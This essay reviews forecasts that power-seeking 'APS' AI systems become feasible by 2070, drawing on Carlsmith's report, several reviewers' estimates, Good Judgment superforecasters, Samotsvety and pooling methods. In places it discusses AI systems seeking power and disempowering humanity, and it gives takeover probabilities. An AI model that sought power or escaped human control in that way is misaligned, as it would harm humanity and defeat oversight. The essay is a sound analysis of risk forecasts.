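Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave the lowest estimate, 10 per cent. He suspected that people would have to understand the goals and motivations of AI systems to build APS systems, and he doubted that anyone would teach a machine its goals by means as crude as training data. If he was right, buying more compute to train larger networks was the wrong route, and the date depended on a scientific understanding that nobody had yet. His view also suggests that APS systems would be safer, because anyone able to build one would already know a good deal about controlling its goals. He accordingly gave 30 per cent to the premise that safe systems would be much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones, compared with Carlsmith's 40.

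Later progress counts against part of this view. Developers have since built increasingly capable agents by training large networks on data, without a settled theory of the networks' goals. This doesn't show the same method will produce APS systems, but it makes the need for such a theory less obvious than it was in 2021.

Garfinkel, a researcher who had written critically about arguments for AI risk, gave 30 per cent and did not explain the number. His long discussion of the definition of an APS system offers some clues to his reasoning.

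### Reasons for expecting them sooner

Soares, then the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, gave a probability of 85 per cent. He wasn't sure where he and Carlsmith disagreed about dates, so he listed the considerations that influenced his view in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares 2021). Carlsmith replied to most of them, and Rob Bensinger summarized some of Soares's answers.

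Soares began by arguing that AI had plausibly come further in the fifty years since about 1970 than it still had to go, even without counting the recent acceleration. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this but thought AI could turn out to be like brain emulation, the project of copying a human brain in software. Neuroscience had also made impressive progress for more than fifty years, yet researchers might still be less than halfway to emulating a brain, because the brain is so complicated and the work needs so much tedious data-gathering.

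Soares also thought that the obvious obstacles to AGI were gone. He said that around 2006, people thought AGI was far off because computers could not recognise images, play Go or StarCraft, write simple programs, or work out which noun a pronoun refers to in a tricky sentence. By 2021, machines had done nearly all of this, and he described the remaining barriers as "mostly intangibles". He accepted that AI still could not program or prove theorems really well, but he expected those abilities to arrive only very shortly before AGI.

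Carlsmith suspected a selection effect, because researchers have an incentive to design new tests of what AI cannot do and have to look harder for them as AI improves. He also noted that people do a huge number of real-world tasks that AI could not do at the time. To dismiss these, Soares had to assume that machines would take over human cognitive work almost all at once, whereas in Cotra's model machines learn short tasks well before long ones. Carlsmith therefore took the unsolved tasks as a sign of how much work remained, while Soares concluded only that the last step had not yet happened.

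Soares then compared AI with other inventions. He argued that when a technology is very far away, experts can point to specific technical hurdles, and that AI had left that stage a few years earlier. He conceded that a technology a little way off might look much the same as one that is close. Still, he placed himself in the second-to-last state of knowledge before AGI, meaning he knew of no project on the brink but would not be shocked to hear of one in two, ten or twenty years.

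Carlsmith answered that people can only recognise hurdles in a technology they understand. Engineers know enough about very fast interstellar spacecraft to say what fuel and materials they would need, but he said AI researchers were "groping around" so much that he would not trust them to spot the hurdles. He sympathised with the idea that five years would not be very surprising, but two was "pushing it". Soares admitted that he had exaggerated slightly, because he thought certain kinds of theorem proving would come just before the end. Bensinger does not specify which kinds in his summary, so later advances in machine proofs do not settle whether they have arrived.

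Soares thought models like Cotra's were conservative. He did not expect human-level intelligence to need human-level compute, and he saw a decent chance that new ideas would matter a lot over fifty years. Carlsmith pointed out that Cotra had already allowed for better algorithms. Soares was closer to the truth on this, because her allowance proved far too small.

Finally, Soares had tried to adjust his expectations until AI progress was faster than he expected about as often as it was slower. He ended up expecting a lot of progress. Carlsmith broadly agreed with this.

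Soares summed up his position on dates as "wanna bet?". Carlsmith said he was open to betting against 85 per cent if Soares meant a demanding kind of AGI, but wanted to work out his own view first. He said he was "mostly leaning on work by other folks". The exchange leaves much of the disagreement unresolved. Soares's arguments are strongest against anyone who is confident that AGI is decades away. His 85 per cent depends on all the remaining difficulties being solved by 2070, which his arguments don't establish.

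Kokotajlo, a researcher who specialises in forecasting AI, gave a more quantitative argument. His median date for APS systems was 2030. He had written a post, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, about what developers could do with twelve orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute, which is a trillion times more. Counting from GPT-3, that would mean training runs of about 10³⁵ FLOP. His argument went roughly as follows:

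1. With the ideas of 2020 and twelve more orders of magnitude of compute, developers would very probably be able to build the systems in question. Kokotajlo's credence was at least 80 per cent.
2. Anyone who believes this should give at least 40 per cent to six orders of magnitude being enough. A much lower number would mean that the person claims to know that the threshold lies in the upper half of the range.
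3. Developers would add about five or six orders of magnitude during the 2020s, so the probability by 2030 is around one half.

For the first step, Kokotajlo relied on trends in how neural networks improve as they grow. Extending the trend lines for existing tests already gave impressive results. Larger networks had also gained new abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples, and he expected more to follow. Carlsmith worried that the post worked on readers' intuitions by making a trillion sound like a lot. Kokotajlo replied that he had written it because a trillion, by itself, did not feel like anything to him. He admitted that he had not yet spelled out the full argument anywhere, even to his own satisfaction.

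They also discussed whether the same reasoning would have misled people in earlier decades. Kokotajlo thought it would not have, because before about 2010 nobody knew how neural networks improve with size, and compute for AI was growing so slowly that a forecaster would have expected it to grow by only one or two orders of magnitude per decade. He thought that if someone had described a giant language model to leading experts in 2010, they would have guessed that it could not even write grammatical English.

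Carlsmith gave a 65 per cent chance that twelve orders of magnitude would be enough and a 25 per cent chance that six would, which came to about 20 per cent by 2030. He cited DeepMind's large language model Gopher, which had gained little from scale in mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense. (Language models have since become strong at mathematics, though not through scale alone.) Both men expected the trends in language models to continue for at least a few more orders of magnitude. They disagreed mainly about what would follow. A program could predict text as well as a person and beat everyone at multiple-choice tests without being an APS system.

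When Kokotajlo learned how Carlsmith's probability was spread, he conceded that the second step did not apply to Carlsmith. Someone with 80 per cent by twelve orders of magnitude has to put a lot of it in the first six, but someone with 65 per cent has more freedom. Kokotajlo added that the difference between 20 and 50 per cent did not matter much for decisions. Carlsmith disagreed, and thought it mattered even more if an early arrival is more dangerous. They were 12 points apart on 2070 and 30 points apart on 2030, so the table above does not show most of their disagreement.

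In a later comment, Kokotajlo argued against Carlsmith using Carlsmith's own numbers. If six orders of magnitude more compute have a 25 per cent chance of being enough and twelve have 65 per cent, the halfway point is perhaps ten. He entered this into an online model of how fast AI would advance and concluded that Carlsmith's credences roughly implied a 50 per cent chance of a "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, by 2033. The result also depends on the model's assumptions about the growth of compute, but it shows how much a forecast for 2070 can change with the expected pace of investment.

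### A median of 2030 and only 77 per cent by 2070

Kokotajlo's two numbers seem hard to reconcile at first. He gave APS systems a 50 per cent chance of becoming feasible within about nine years, but added only 27 percentage points for the forty years after that. Expressed as a constant yearly chance within each period, his forecast is about 7 per cent a year until 2030 and about 2 per cent a year from then until 2070.

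Kokotajlo's compute argument may explain this, though he made it about 2030, not 2070. The 2020s were unusual because developers were raising their spending on training very quickly. That cannot go on for long because the size of the economy limits spending, and compute then grows only as fast as chips and algorithms improve. Each later decade therefore adds fewer orders of magnitude of compute and less probability that such AI becomes feasible. Kokotajlo also thought the 2020s were special because training runs would pass through the range that seems comparable to a human brain.

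His remaining doubt was that even twelve orders of magnitude might not be enough. He put the chance of this at up to 20 per cent, close to the 23 per cent chance he gave to APS systems not becoming feasible by 2070. On this reading, he thought that scaling up neural networks would probably work soon if it worked at all, and that nobody knew what would work if it didn't. Many people who expect AI early have similar forecasts, and if a long time passes without APS systems, they should then expect an even longer wait.

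### What counts as an APS system

If two forecasters knew exactly which machines people could build in 2070, they could disagree about whether the timelines premise had come true only by defining it differently. With that knowledge, Carlsmith and Kokotajlo would probably agree, because they differ over what scaled-up networks will be able to do. It is much less clear whether several other reviewers would agree with Carlsmith.

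Garfinkel thought that the concept of an APS system was a large improvement on "transformative AI" and "AGI", but he found its three-part definition inelegant. He suggested defining an APS system as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant, lasting power over its users. Carlsmith objected that this would include systems that can write plans for gaining power but do not use them to pursue any objective. He had also deliberately defined advanced capability relative to today's world, so that a system that could have gained much power in 2021 would still count as advanced in 2060, even if better defences prevented it from doing so by then.

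Garfinkel was also uneasy about counting many cooperating programs as one system. Large networks of people and tools do most of the work in human tasks such as engineering. The International Space Station, for example, involved thousands of people with different skills. He expected machines that took over such work to be considerably modular too, and proposed a definition that might exclude a loose network of thousands of separate models. Carlsmith accepted that the difference could matter for safety, but did not want people to conclude that modular systems avoid the problems he described. Anyone who expects modular automation and adopts Garfinkel's narrower definition should give the timelines premise a lower probability, even if their view of AI progress stays the same.

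They also disagreed about what planning is. Garfinkel's example was AlphaGo, whose full version uses Monte Carlo tree search to examine possible continuations of the game before it moves. Without the search, the network produces a move directly from the current position. For Garfinkel, only the full version plans, because it can improve its move by searching for longer without further training. Carlsmith's looser standard was that a system plans if something like a simulation of the consequences helps to determine what it does. A network could in principle run such a simulation internally while producing a single move.

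Garfinkel eventually accepted that a network might plan in this looser sense, but thought it would need very many layers. Another commenter doubted this, since networks can absorb much of the benefit of search during training. Garfinkel did not think the question mattered much in practice, because he expected other kinds of network to be more important. The dispute therefore probably explains little of the 35-point gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's. For Garfinkel, the most relevant evidence on whether planning can develop by itself in simple kinds of network would be models that do dramatically better with more time to think. Developers have since built such models, which should make him more inclined to expect planning systems.

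His discussion of the word "objectives" also shows that the definition doesn't require ambition. A couch potato who spends most of the day at home playing video games makes plans and understands what power is, and Carlsmith agreed that such a person is a strategically aware agentic planner. Only a lack of advanced capability keeps the couch potato from being dangerous. A forecaster who pictures an APS system as a machine bent on conquest is therefore assuming more than the premise requires, and may give the premise too low a probability.

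Instead of Carlsmith's definition, Soares used his own concept of AI "worth worrying about", meaning systems that can reason long and deeply enough to reach what he called "the Scary Stuff", such as nanotechnology. He suspected that his idea of agentic planning was much weaker than Carlsmith's. He thought any system that can design a machine to behave in a specified way in the real world must be concentrating on consequences, which he was willing to call planning. He also didn't think strategic awareness affected his forecast much.

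The weaker idea of planning includes more systems, but the higher capability requirement excludes some, because a system that can invent working nanotechnology is far more capable than a program that outdoes every human at hacking. Soares's 85 per cent is thus not quite a forecast of Carlsmith's premise. If he was 85 per cent confident of systems at that level, he should have been at least as confident of the less capable ones that Carlsmith also counted.

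Carlsmith gave 35 per cent to the premise being false, and the most salient scenario to him was a world whose AI is "sphexish", a word that comes from a wasp known for repeating a fixed routine whatever the circumstances. Such systems might do a great deal of useful work, but their planning would be too brittle or narrow for them to respond to opportunities to gain power. He compared this with the engineer Eric Drexler's vision, in which AI takes the form of many separate services. By contrast, a perfect butler who defers to his employer in everything would still count as an APS system, because he plans and knows how the world works. So some of Carlsmith's doubt concerned the kind of AI that people would build, and someone could share it while expecting very rapid progress.

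Thorstad, a philosopher, wanted a clearer account of what agentic planning is and how wide a system's strategic awareness has to be, but he still put the probability at 75 per cent. Lifland also asked for a clearer account of strategic awareness. Without one, a forecaster has to decide whether a system must understand world affairs or only, for instance, the politics of one company.

Anonymous 2 was also hesitant about the definition, and wanted the report to say more about present and future technology as a whole ecosystem. If the reviewer really meant over 99 per cent, the most natural explanation is that they read the definition generously, so that networks of fairly ordinary software and people come close to qualifying. A forecaster who read it strictly would need extraordinary confidence in AI progress to reach that number. The ambiguity about the decimal point makes it unwise to base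 any conclusion on this review.

### High probabilities of feasibility and low probabilities of catastrophe

Thorstad and Kokotajlo gave the timelines premise similar probabilities, 75 and 77 per cent, but their totals, 0.00002 and 65 per cent, differ by a factor of about three million. Thorstad wanted a more positive argument that AI systems would tend to seek power, and doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. He gave 0.1 per cent to the premise that safe systems would be much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, and 0.5 per cent to the premise that power-seeking by AI systems would disempower nearly everyone. If he had been certain that APS systems would become feasible, his total would have risen only to 0.00003 per cent.

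His total amused some commenters under the *Reviews* post, and one reader recommended a calibration exercise. Another replied that very low credences are not wrong in principle, because anyone who divides their belief among millions of possibilities must have many such credences, but still found some of the reviewers' numbers ridiculous.

Wallace gave a 10 per cent probability that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and Anonymous 1 gave 90 per cent, but both put the probability of catastrophe at about 2 per cent. Anonymous 1 expected people to learn from early accidents, so gave only 10 per cent to deployed systems causing damage on the scale of a trillion dollars. Wallace's probabilities for the later premises multiply to about 17 per cent, more than twice Carlsmith's 7.9, although this leaves out the last premise, for which Wallace gave no number. The reviewer most doubtful about feasibility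 was therefore more worried than Carlsmith about what would happen if APS systems became feasible.

Lifland gave the same 65 per cent as Carlsmith for feasibility but reached a total of 30 per cent, about six times Carlsmith's. In an exchange that does not bear on when APS systems become feasible, he argued that Carlsmith's framing led people to underestimate the danger. Readers who go through the premises tend to ask how likely a particular AI system is to disempower humanity. Lifland thought they should also ask which positions would put humanity within reach of a good outcome, as board game players ask which positions would put them within reach of winning. Humanity would need to reach a state in which none of the many groups able to build a dangerous system ever deploys one. Carlsmith agreed that this state was necessary and that he could have emphasized it more, but thought that forecasting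 good outcomes in general would bring in too many other questions, such as people misusing AI. Lifland replied that even a forecast limited to obvious catastrophes requires some idea of which states would be stable.

For the most pessimistic reviewers, however, the timelines premise matters a great deal. Soares used Carlsmith's three-premise version of the argument and gave the premises 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77. Of the remaining 23 points, 15 come from the chance that APS systems do not become feasible by 2070. He said that most of humanity's chance of survival, on his numbers, came from having more time than he expected, and that he would give much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070. Aschenbrenner also tied his relative optimism to his dates. He expected APS systems to come well after other capable AI, so he thought people would have more experience and better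 tools by then, including other AI systems that could help make APS systems safe.

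## The Good Judgment superforecasters

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters working with Good Judgment answered the same questions that Carlsmith's invited reviewers had. Good Judgment is a company that grew out of a research project on why some people predict events better than others.

Most superforecasters earned the title in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran in the early 2010s. Participants gave probabilities for geopolitical events, and researchers scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known. Good Judgment also recruits superforecasters from among the highly accurate performers on its public forecasting site, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper from the Forecasting Research Institute. The paper cites research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several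 years of geopolitical questions. Kokotajlo, one of the invited reviewers, examined this work in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) and called it important evidence about how to make accurate predictions.

### How the study worked

The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, took over the project and gave Good Judgment a $231,000 contract to review his report. Carlsmith published the results, with a spreadsheet of individual answers, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

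The superforecasters completed almost the same survey as the invited reviewers, with one added question about the "multiple-stage fallacy": whether multiplying their probabilities for the premises gave a different total from the one they would have estimated directly. Good Judgment also collected their probabilities for AGI by three dates.

In the first round each person worked alone. Ten of the 21 were labeled "AI expert" and eleven "non-expert". Seventeen allowed Good Judgment to publish their reviews, and the four who declined were all AI experts.

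Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where superforecasters could work as a team, challenge one another and change their answers. Other superforecasters added their judgments at this stage. In May 2023 Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round of updates and took the median of everyone's most recent forecast.

### The first-round answers

The first-round median for the timelines premise was 67.5 per cent, close to Carlsmith's 65. The AI experts had a median of 75 per cent and the others 60.

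| Probability that APS systems are feasible by 2070 | AI experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20% | 2 | 3 |
| 35% | 1 | 1 |
| 60 to 70% | 2 | 3 |
| 80 to 91.5% | 5 | 4 |

The 21 superforecasters were split, which the median does not show. Seven put the probability that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 at 35 per cent or less, and fourteen put it at 60 per cent or more. Over two-fifths of the group gave 80 per cent or more. Only five were within ten points of Carlsmith's estimate.

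The invited reviewers' answers have a similar gap. Three of them gave 30 per cent or less, and the next lowest gave 55. None of the 33 people in the two groups chose a number above 35 but below 55 per cent. People may first decide whether such machines are coming this century and then decide how sure they are, or the two camps may have had different machines in mind, but we can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

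Whether a forecaster was labeled an AI expert explains little of the split, since three of the ten experts and four of the eleven non-experts were in the lower camp. The 15-point difference between the experts' and non-experts' medians could easily be chance, because both groups are so small.

Two superforecasters gave less than 10 per cent, a range Carlsmith had called "weirdly confident", and none gave more than 91.5 per cent. The mean of the 21 answers is about 59 per cent, so the first-round result is above or below Carlsmith's estimate depending on whether one uses the median or the mean.

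### What the low and high forecasters doubted

Carlsmith's second premise is that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems if they are feasible. Forecasters' answers on this premise help show what kind of doubt or confidence lay behind their first estimates. The last column gives the product of each forecaster's two estimates.

| Superforecaster | Feasible by 2070 | Strong incentives, if feasible | Both |
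|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert 2 | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| AI expert 6 | 9% | 95% | 9% |
| AI expert 2 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Non-expert 8 | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| AI expert 8 | 35% | 100% | 35% |
| Non-expert 5 | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Non-expert 9 | 90% | 99% | 89% |
| AI expert 10 | 91.5% | 89% | 81% |

AI experts 2 and 6 were nearly certain that people would want to build APS systems if they could, and about 90 per cent sure that they would not be able to by 2070. Their doubt was therefore about the technology, its cost, or whether anything would meet the definition. Wallace, the most sceptical of the invited reviewers, had given similar answers, with 10 per cent for feasibility and 80 per cent for incentives.

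Non-expert 8's estimates imply that APS systems are unlikely to become feasible and that, even if they do, the economy will probably rely on other kinds of AI. Non-expert 2 was the least confident about feasibility and undecided about the incentives to build APS systems.

The forecasters who were confident about feasibility also differed from one another. Non-expert 9 expected APS systems to be feasible and the incentives to build them to be strong. Non-expert 5 was just as sure about feasibility but thought strong incentives would probably be absent. Thorstad had given similar answers, with 75 per cent for feasibility and 20 per cent for incentives.

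Non-expert 5 and AI expert 8 were 55 points apart on the timelines premise, yet they gave nearly the same probability, 36 and 35 per cent, to APS systems being both feasible and strongly in demand. Some of this may be coincidence. But the premise doesn't specify what "financially feasible" means, so a forecaster who expected APS systems to be possible but too expensive to be worth building could have given a lower probability to either the timelines premise or the next one, on demand.

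This can't account for the whole split, though. The seven people in the lower camp had a median of 90 per cent for incentives, and the nine who gave 80 per cent or more for feasibility had a median of 89, so the two groups agreed about demand but disagreed about what people would be able to build.

### One forecaster, two meanings of strategic awareness

AI expert 10 answered every question twice, once for each of two definitions of strategic awareness. Lifland had complained that the term was unclear, and the two sets of answers are a small test of how much that matters.

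One forecaster gave two answers, based on different definitions. Carlsmith found that this distorted the medians in the spreadsheet, so he averaged the two answers after discussing it with Good Judgment. For the timelines premise the average is 91.5 per cent. Because neither answer can exceed 100 per cent, both must be at least 83 per cent, so the choice of definition changed this forecaster's answer by at most 17 points. Counting both answers separately would have raised the first-round median from 67.5 per cent to 68.75 per cent.

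That is mildly reassuring, but it is about the panel's most confident forecaster. Someone who expects very capable AI has little reason to care how broad its understanding of power must be. The definition could matter much more to a forecaster at 35 per cent, who might expect AI to meet a narrow definition but not a broad one.

### From 67.5 to 80 per cent

The final median for the timelines premise was 80 per cent, 12.5 points above the earlier one. Several things changed between the two medians, so the increase does not mean that one group of people became that much more confident.

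The group had changed because other superforecasters had joined. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), a newsletter on a personal website, describes a 43-person panel with the same AGI forecasts. If that figure is right and also applies to the timelines premise, about half of the people behind the 80 per cent had not taken part in the first round. The newsletter is a weak source for the panel's size.

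The participants had also read one another's arguments. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two rounds, in November 2022 and March 2023. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, notes that another superforecaster survey, from 2022, took place before ChatGPT led many people to shorten their estimates. Any of these changes could have raised the median, and the published figures do not separate their effects.

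The rise also need not reflect a broad change of opinion. In the first round, the two forecasters just below 80 per cent gave 67.5 and 70 per cent. If only those two had moved to 80, the median of the original 21 would have become 80. Adding four newcomers who each gave 80 per cent or more would have had the same effect, even if nobody had changed their mind. The public spreadsheet has only one combined number per question for the final round, so it doesn't show whether the seven sceptics changed their minds.

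For most purposes the final figure is still better to quote, because it draws on more people with more information. Good Judgment would presumably agree. Its paper *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* describes superforecasting as a "team-based process" whose signal comes from aggregation, so the isolated answers of September 2022 would be an intermediate step. Good Judgment sells that process, so it has an interest in saying this. The first round is more useful for seeing how much able forecasters disagree before they hear from one another.

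Group discussion can also weaken a forecast, because people who have spent months exchanging arguments may come to share the same errors, leaving their twenty-one judgments less able to correct one another. The first round was not fully independent either, because everyone had been reviewing a document that contained Carlsmith's 65 per cent. There is little sign that the number pulled them towards it, since nobody gave exactly 65 and most answers were far away. But they had all read the same selection of evidence, including his list of other people's forecasts.

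### A record on short-range questions

The case for listening to superforecasters rests on their record with questions that resolve soon. The Forecasting Research Institute credits them with accuracy "over short time horizons" in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that nobody has evaluated them on forecasts reaching as far as 2070.

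Some of the skill probably transfers to a question about 2070, because good forecasters start from how often similar things have happened, avoid being surer than the evidence allows, and change their minds in small steps. However, forecasters in a tournament can usually find comparable cases, such as earlier elections or ceasefires, and they learn within months how each guess turned out. The timelines premise has no obvious comparison class, as the gap between Davidson's and Cotra's estimates shows, and forecasters won't learn the outcome in time to correct bad habits.

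The question was also less precise than a tournament question. The superforecasters' survey closely followed a questionnaire that Aschenbrenner and others had filled in, where Open Philanthropy described the claims as "imprecisely operationalized" and asked only for a "loose sense" of where the reviewer stood. Without a fixed rule for deciding the outcome, a superforecaster has to guess what the claim means before estimating how likely it is, and a good forecasting record is no particular help with that.

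The survey included only one version of the claim, with one definition and one year. The 80 per cent forecast is consistent with a median date in the 2030s or in the 2050s, which would have very different consequences for anyone preparing for such systems. The forecasts also depend heavily on the milestone, since the same panel gave AGI by 2070 only 40 per cent. They vary between groups of superforecasters too. A different group, from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, gave AGI by 2070 just 13 per cent at around the same time, though its definition of AGI may have differed.

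Some evidence suggests that superforecasters were too cautious about AI. *Futures of Intelligence* reports that a retrospective analysis of AI benchmarks from 2022 to 2025 found that both superforecasters and experts had systematically underestimated progress. This is a second-hand report, and scoring well on a benchmark is far short of being an APS system. Still, the finding is consistent with how superforecasters' views have since changed. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how important AI would turn out to be. The superforecasters' most common answer changed from "technology of the decade" in the first wave to "technology of the century" by the eighth.

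If superforecasters tend to underestimate the pace of AI progress, it makes sense to treat 80 per cent as slightly too low. Being a few years late about a mathematics benchmark would badly damage a forecast for 2030, but it matters much less for 2070, which is decades away. A sceptic who doubts that the economy will ever need strategically aware planners could also be wrong about every benchmark and still give the same probability.

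### How far to defer to the panel

The panel put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 at 1 per cent, against Carlsmith's 5 per cent, although it was more confident than he was that APS systems would be feasible. The disagreement about danger therefore did not come from doubts about the pace of AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a similar finding. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people worried about AI and sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and found that progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux between them.

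Carlsmith said that he had updated only somewhat towards the panel, thinking mainly of the total risk. He had read the written reviews, but their arguments didn't move him much. He was unsure how far to defer to numbers alone when he didn't find the reasoning persuasive, especially on long-range questions. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people rated the danger lower than he did, so learning of more such people didn't surprise him much.

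He also gave the best reply to the first of these reasons. He thought much of forecasting is deciding how heavily to weigh each consideration, rather than knowing which considerations exist. Two people can list the same five points and arrive at 20 and 80 per cent. Successful forecasters may succeed because they weigh considerations well, and this skill is hard to put into a written review. If so, finding the reviews unpersuasive is weak evidence that their forecasts are wrong.

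His second concession was that the superforecasters' lower risk estimate had to make him somewhat less confident in his view, because a higher one would have made him more confident. The more strongly he had expected a lower estimate, the less his confidence should fall, and he thought he would have expected one. The same reasoning raises his estimate for the timelines premise. Someone who would have lowered a 65 per cent estimate if the panel had said 40 should raise it if the panel says 80.

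A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the study deserved far more attention than it was getting. The reader saw it as an outside check on the views of the effective altruism movement's large organisations about where money should go, but allowed that some of the superforecasters might belong to the movement themselves. The point is fairly strong for dates, because a panel recruited for accuracy is much less likely to share the leanings of Carlsmith's own circle, and its first-round median was within three percentage points of his.

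Deferring to the panel on this premise changes little for anyone who starts near Carlsmith. Averaging his 65 per cent with the panel's final 80 gives 72.5 per cent, and adopting the panel's figure outright would raise his estimate of total risk from 5.1 to 6.3 per cent if the other premises stayed the same. Wallace would move much further, from 10 to 45 per cent, if he gave the panel as much weight as himself. The seven superforecasters in the lower camp give some support to someone in his position, but they were outnumbered two to one even before the final round, and a forecaster who stays at 10 per cent needs a reason to think that the other fourteen made the same mistake.

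## Readers' own numbers and pooled estimates

Some readers who weren't invited to review Carlsmith's report also made numerical estimates for its argument. Very few of them published a new figure for the timelines premise. Most forecast a different milestone, a later date or the total risk, and some reused the invited reviewers' answers.

### Samotsvety's five questions

Samotsvety is a forecasting group that Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, started as a team on a public forecasting site. They later invited others with strong records, including a few superforecasters. The group discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over several weekly meetings. In September 2022 Lifland published eleven members' answers to five questions, with a separate figure for the five who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined:

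| Question | All eleven | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS systems | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

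None of these is a forecast of the timelines premise. APS systems appear only in the first question, as part of its condition. The three AGI questions came from the FTX Foundation, which defined AGI roughly as AI that transforms the world as profoundly as cheap, complete substitutes for human labour would. This definition is close to that of transformative AI and does not mention planning or strategic awareness.

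The takeover forecasts imply a minimum probability for APS systems. A takeover would almost certainly require APS systems, so the member who gave a takeover by 2100 a 91.5 per cent chance should give APS systems at least that chance by then. For the whole group the minimum is only about 25 per cent, and 2100 is thirty years later than Carlsmith's date.

The AGI answers allow a rough estimate for 2070. A straight line between 32 per cent in 2042 and 73 per cent in 2100 gives 52 per cent, and a constant yearly chance between the same two points gives 56 per cent. Both are below Carlsmith's 65 per cent, but AGI is probably harder to reach than his milestone.

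Another difference is that the 81 per cent figure for transformative AI excludes futures in which a catastrophe comes first, while the 73 per cent figure for AGI includes them. If the two milestones were identical, the gap would imply a chance of about 10 per cent that a catastrophe prevents AGI this century. Carlsmith's premise also includes those futures, so a forecaster who fears nuclear war or a pandemic should lower their number accordingly.

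### Two readers with a number for APS systems

A reader who summarised the report for a course project, and posted the summary on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, assigned the timelines premise a probability of 75 per cent. The reader argued that biology limits the human brain's cell count, energy supply and signal speed, and that machines need not share those limits. They acknowledged that general intelligence might be very hard to replicate, but thought recent progress made that seem less likely. They also noted that the report says less about this premise than about any other.

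Under another summary of the report, a commenter put the probability of APS systems by 2035 at about 95 per cent, which implies at least 95 per cent by 2070. The commenter thought that several processes in AI research were already speeding one another up, and that any forecast that left out this feedback would predict APS systems far too late. Neither reader published a calculation. People who volunteer a number on a forum have usually thought about the subject for some time, but they also tend to be people who consider it urgent.

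### A survey that skipped the premise

Bates collected new probabilities for Carlsmith's argument by surveying 42 readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, 14 of whom called themselves full or marginal experts. Bates reported the results in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay posted in 2022 under the name Froolow as an entry in an FTX Future Fund contest.

The results include no estimate for the timelines premise, because the contest asked about the risk once AGI exists. The first row of the table gives the probability of strong incentives to build AGI systems, given that someone has invented AGI, and the average answer was 97 per cent.

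The survey asked when AGI would arrive. Seven people named a year after 2070 and three named 2070. If all 42 respondents gave a year, 32 of them, or 76 per cent, expected AGI before 2070. That figure is a share of respondents, not a probability, since someone whose best guess is 2065 may think AGI by 2070 is only slightly more likely than not. One respondent named a year in the past and said this was not a mistake.

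To combine the answers, Bates borrowed a method from a paper on why humanity has seen no alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for the first premise, another's for the second, and so on, then multiplies them. Bates repeated this 5,000 times and summarised the results as a 1.6 per cent risk that AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. As a check, Bates also applied the method to the original numbers from Carlsmith and ten reviewers. That calculation included the timelines premise, but the answers it used were already public.

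A second model by the same author, built on the same survey, makes the risk depend on when AGI is invented. The outcome turns on whether the work of making AI safe is finished before the steps that lead to catastrophe. Moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk, because researchers get more time. The author doubted that the model was good enough to estimate how much a single year of delay is worth.

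### A curve fitted to the reviewers

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive computer model. Users can enter their own six probabilities, choose a reviewer's, or treat the reviewers' disagreement as a probability distribution.

For the last option, Martin and colleagues converted each reviewer's probability into log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and fitted a bell curve with the same median and spread as the converted answers. For the final premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, most of the distribution lies close to 100 per cent. For the timelines premise, the distribution is almost flat, so an expert's answer could fall nearly anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent.

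The flat curve fairly represents how little the reviewers agreed, but it treats the range between 30 and 55 per cent as about as likely as any other, even though no reviewer gave an answer there. It also has to be reduced to a single number before it can serve as a forecast, and there are several ways to do that.

### Pooling the twelve reviewers

The simplest way to pool the reviewers' twelve answers for the timelines premise is to take the median, which is 70 per cent, midway between the sixth and seventh answers of 65 and 75. The mean is about 63 per cent, counting "over 99%" as 99.

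The third method uses odds. A probability of 75 per cent is odds of 3 to 1, and 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. With *n* forecasters, the geometric mean of odds is

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ).

The geometric mean of the twelve reviewers' odds is 2.16 to 1 (the twelfth root of their product, about 10,180), which is a probability of 2.16/3.16, or about 68 per cent. Dropping the highest and lowest answers first, as Samotsvety did, gives 66 per cent.

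All four results lie between 63 and 70 per cent, so the choice of method hardly matters here. A single ambiguous answer matters more. Reading the anonymous reviewer's "over 99%" as 0.99 per cent changes every result:

| Method | Counted as 99% | Counted as 0.99% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 70% | 65% |
| Mean | 63% | 54% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 68% | 50% |
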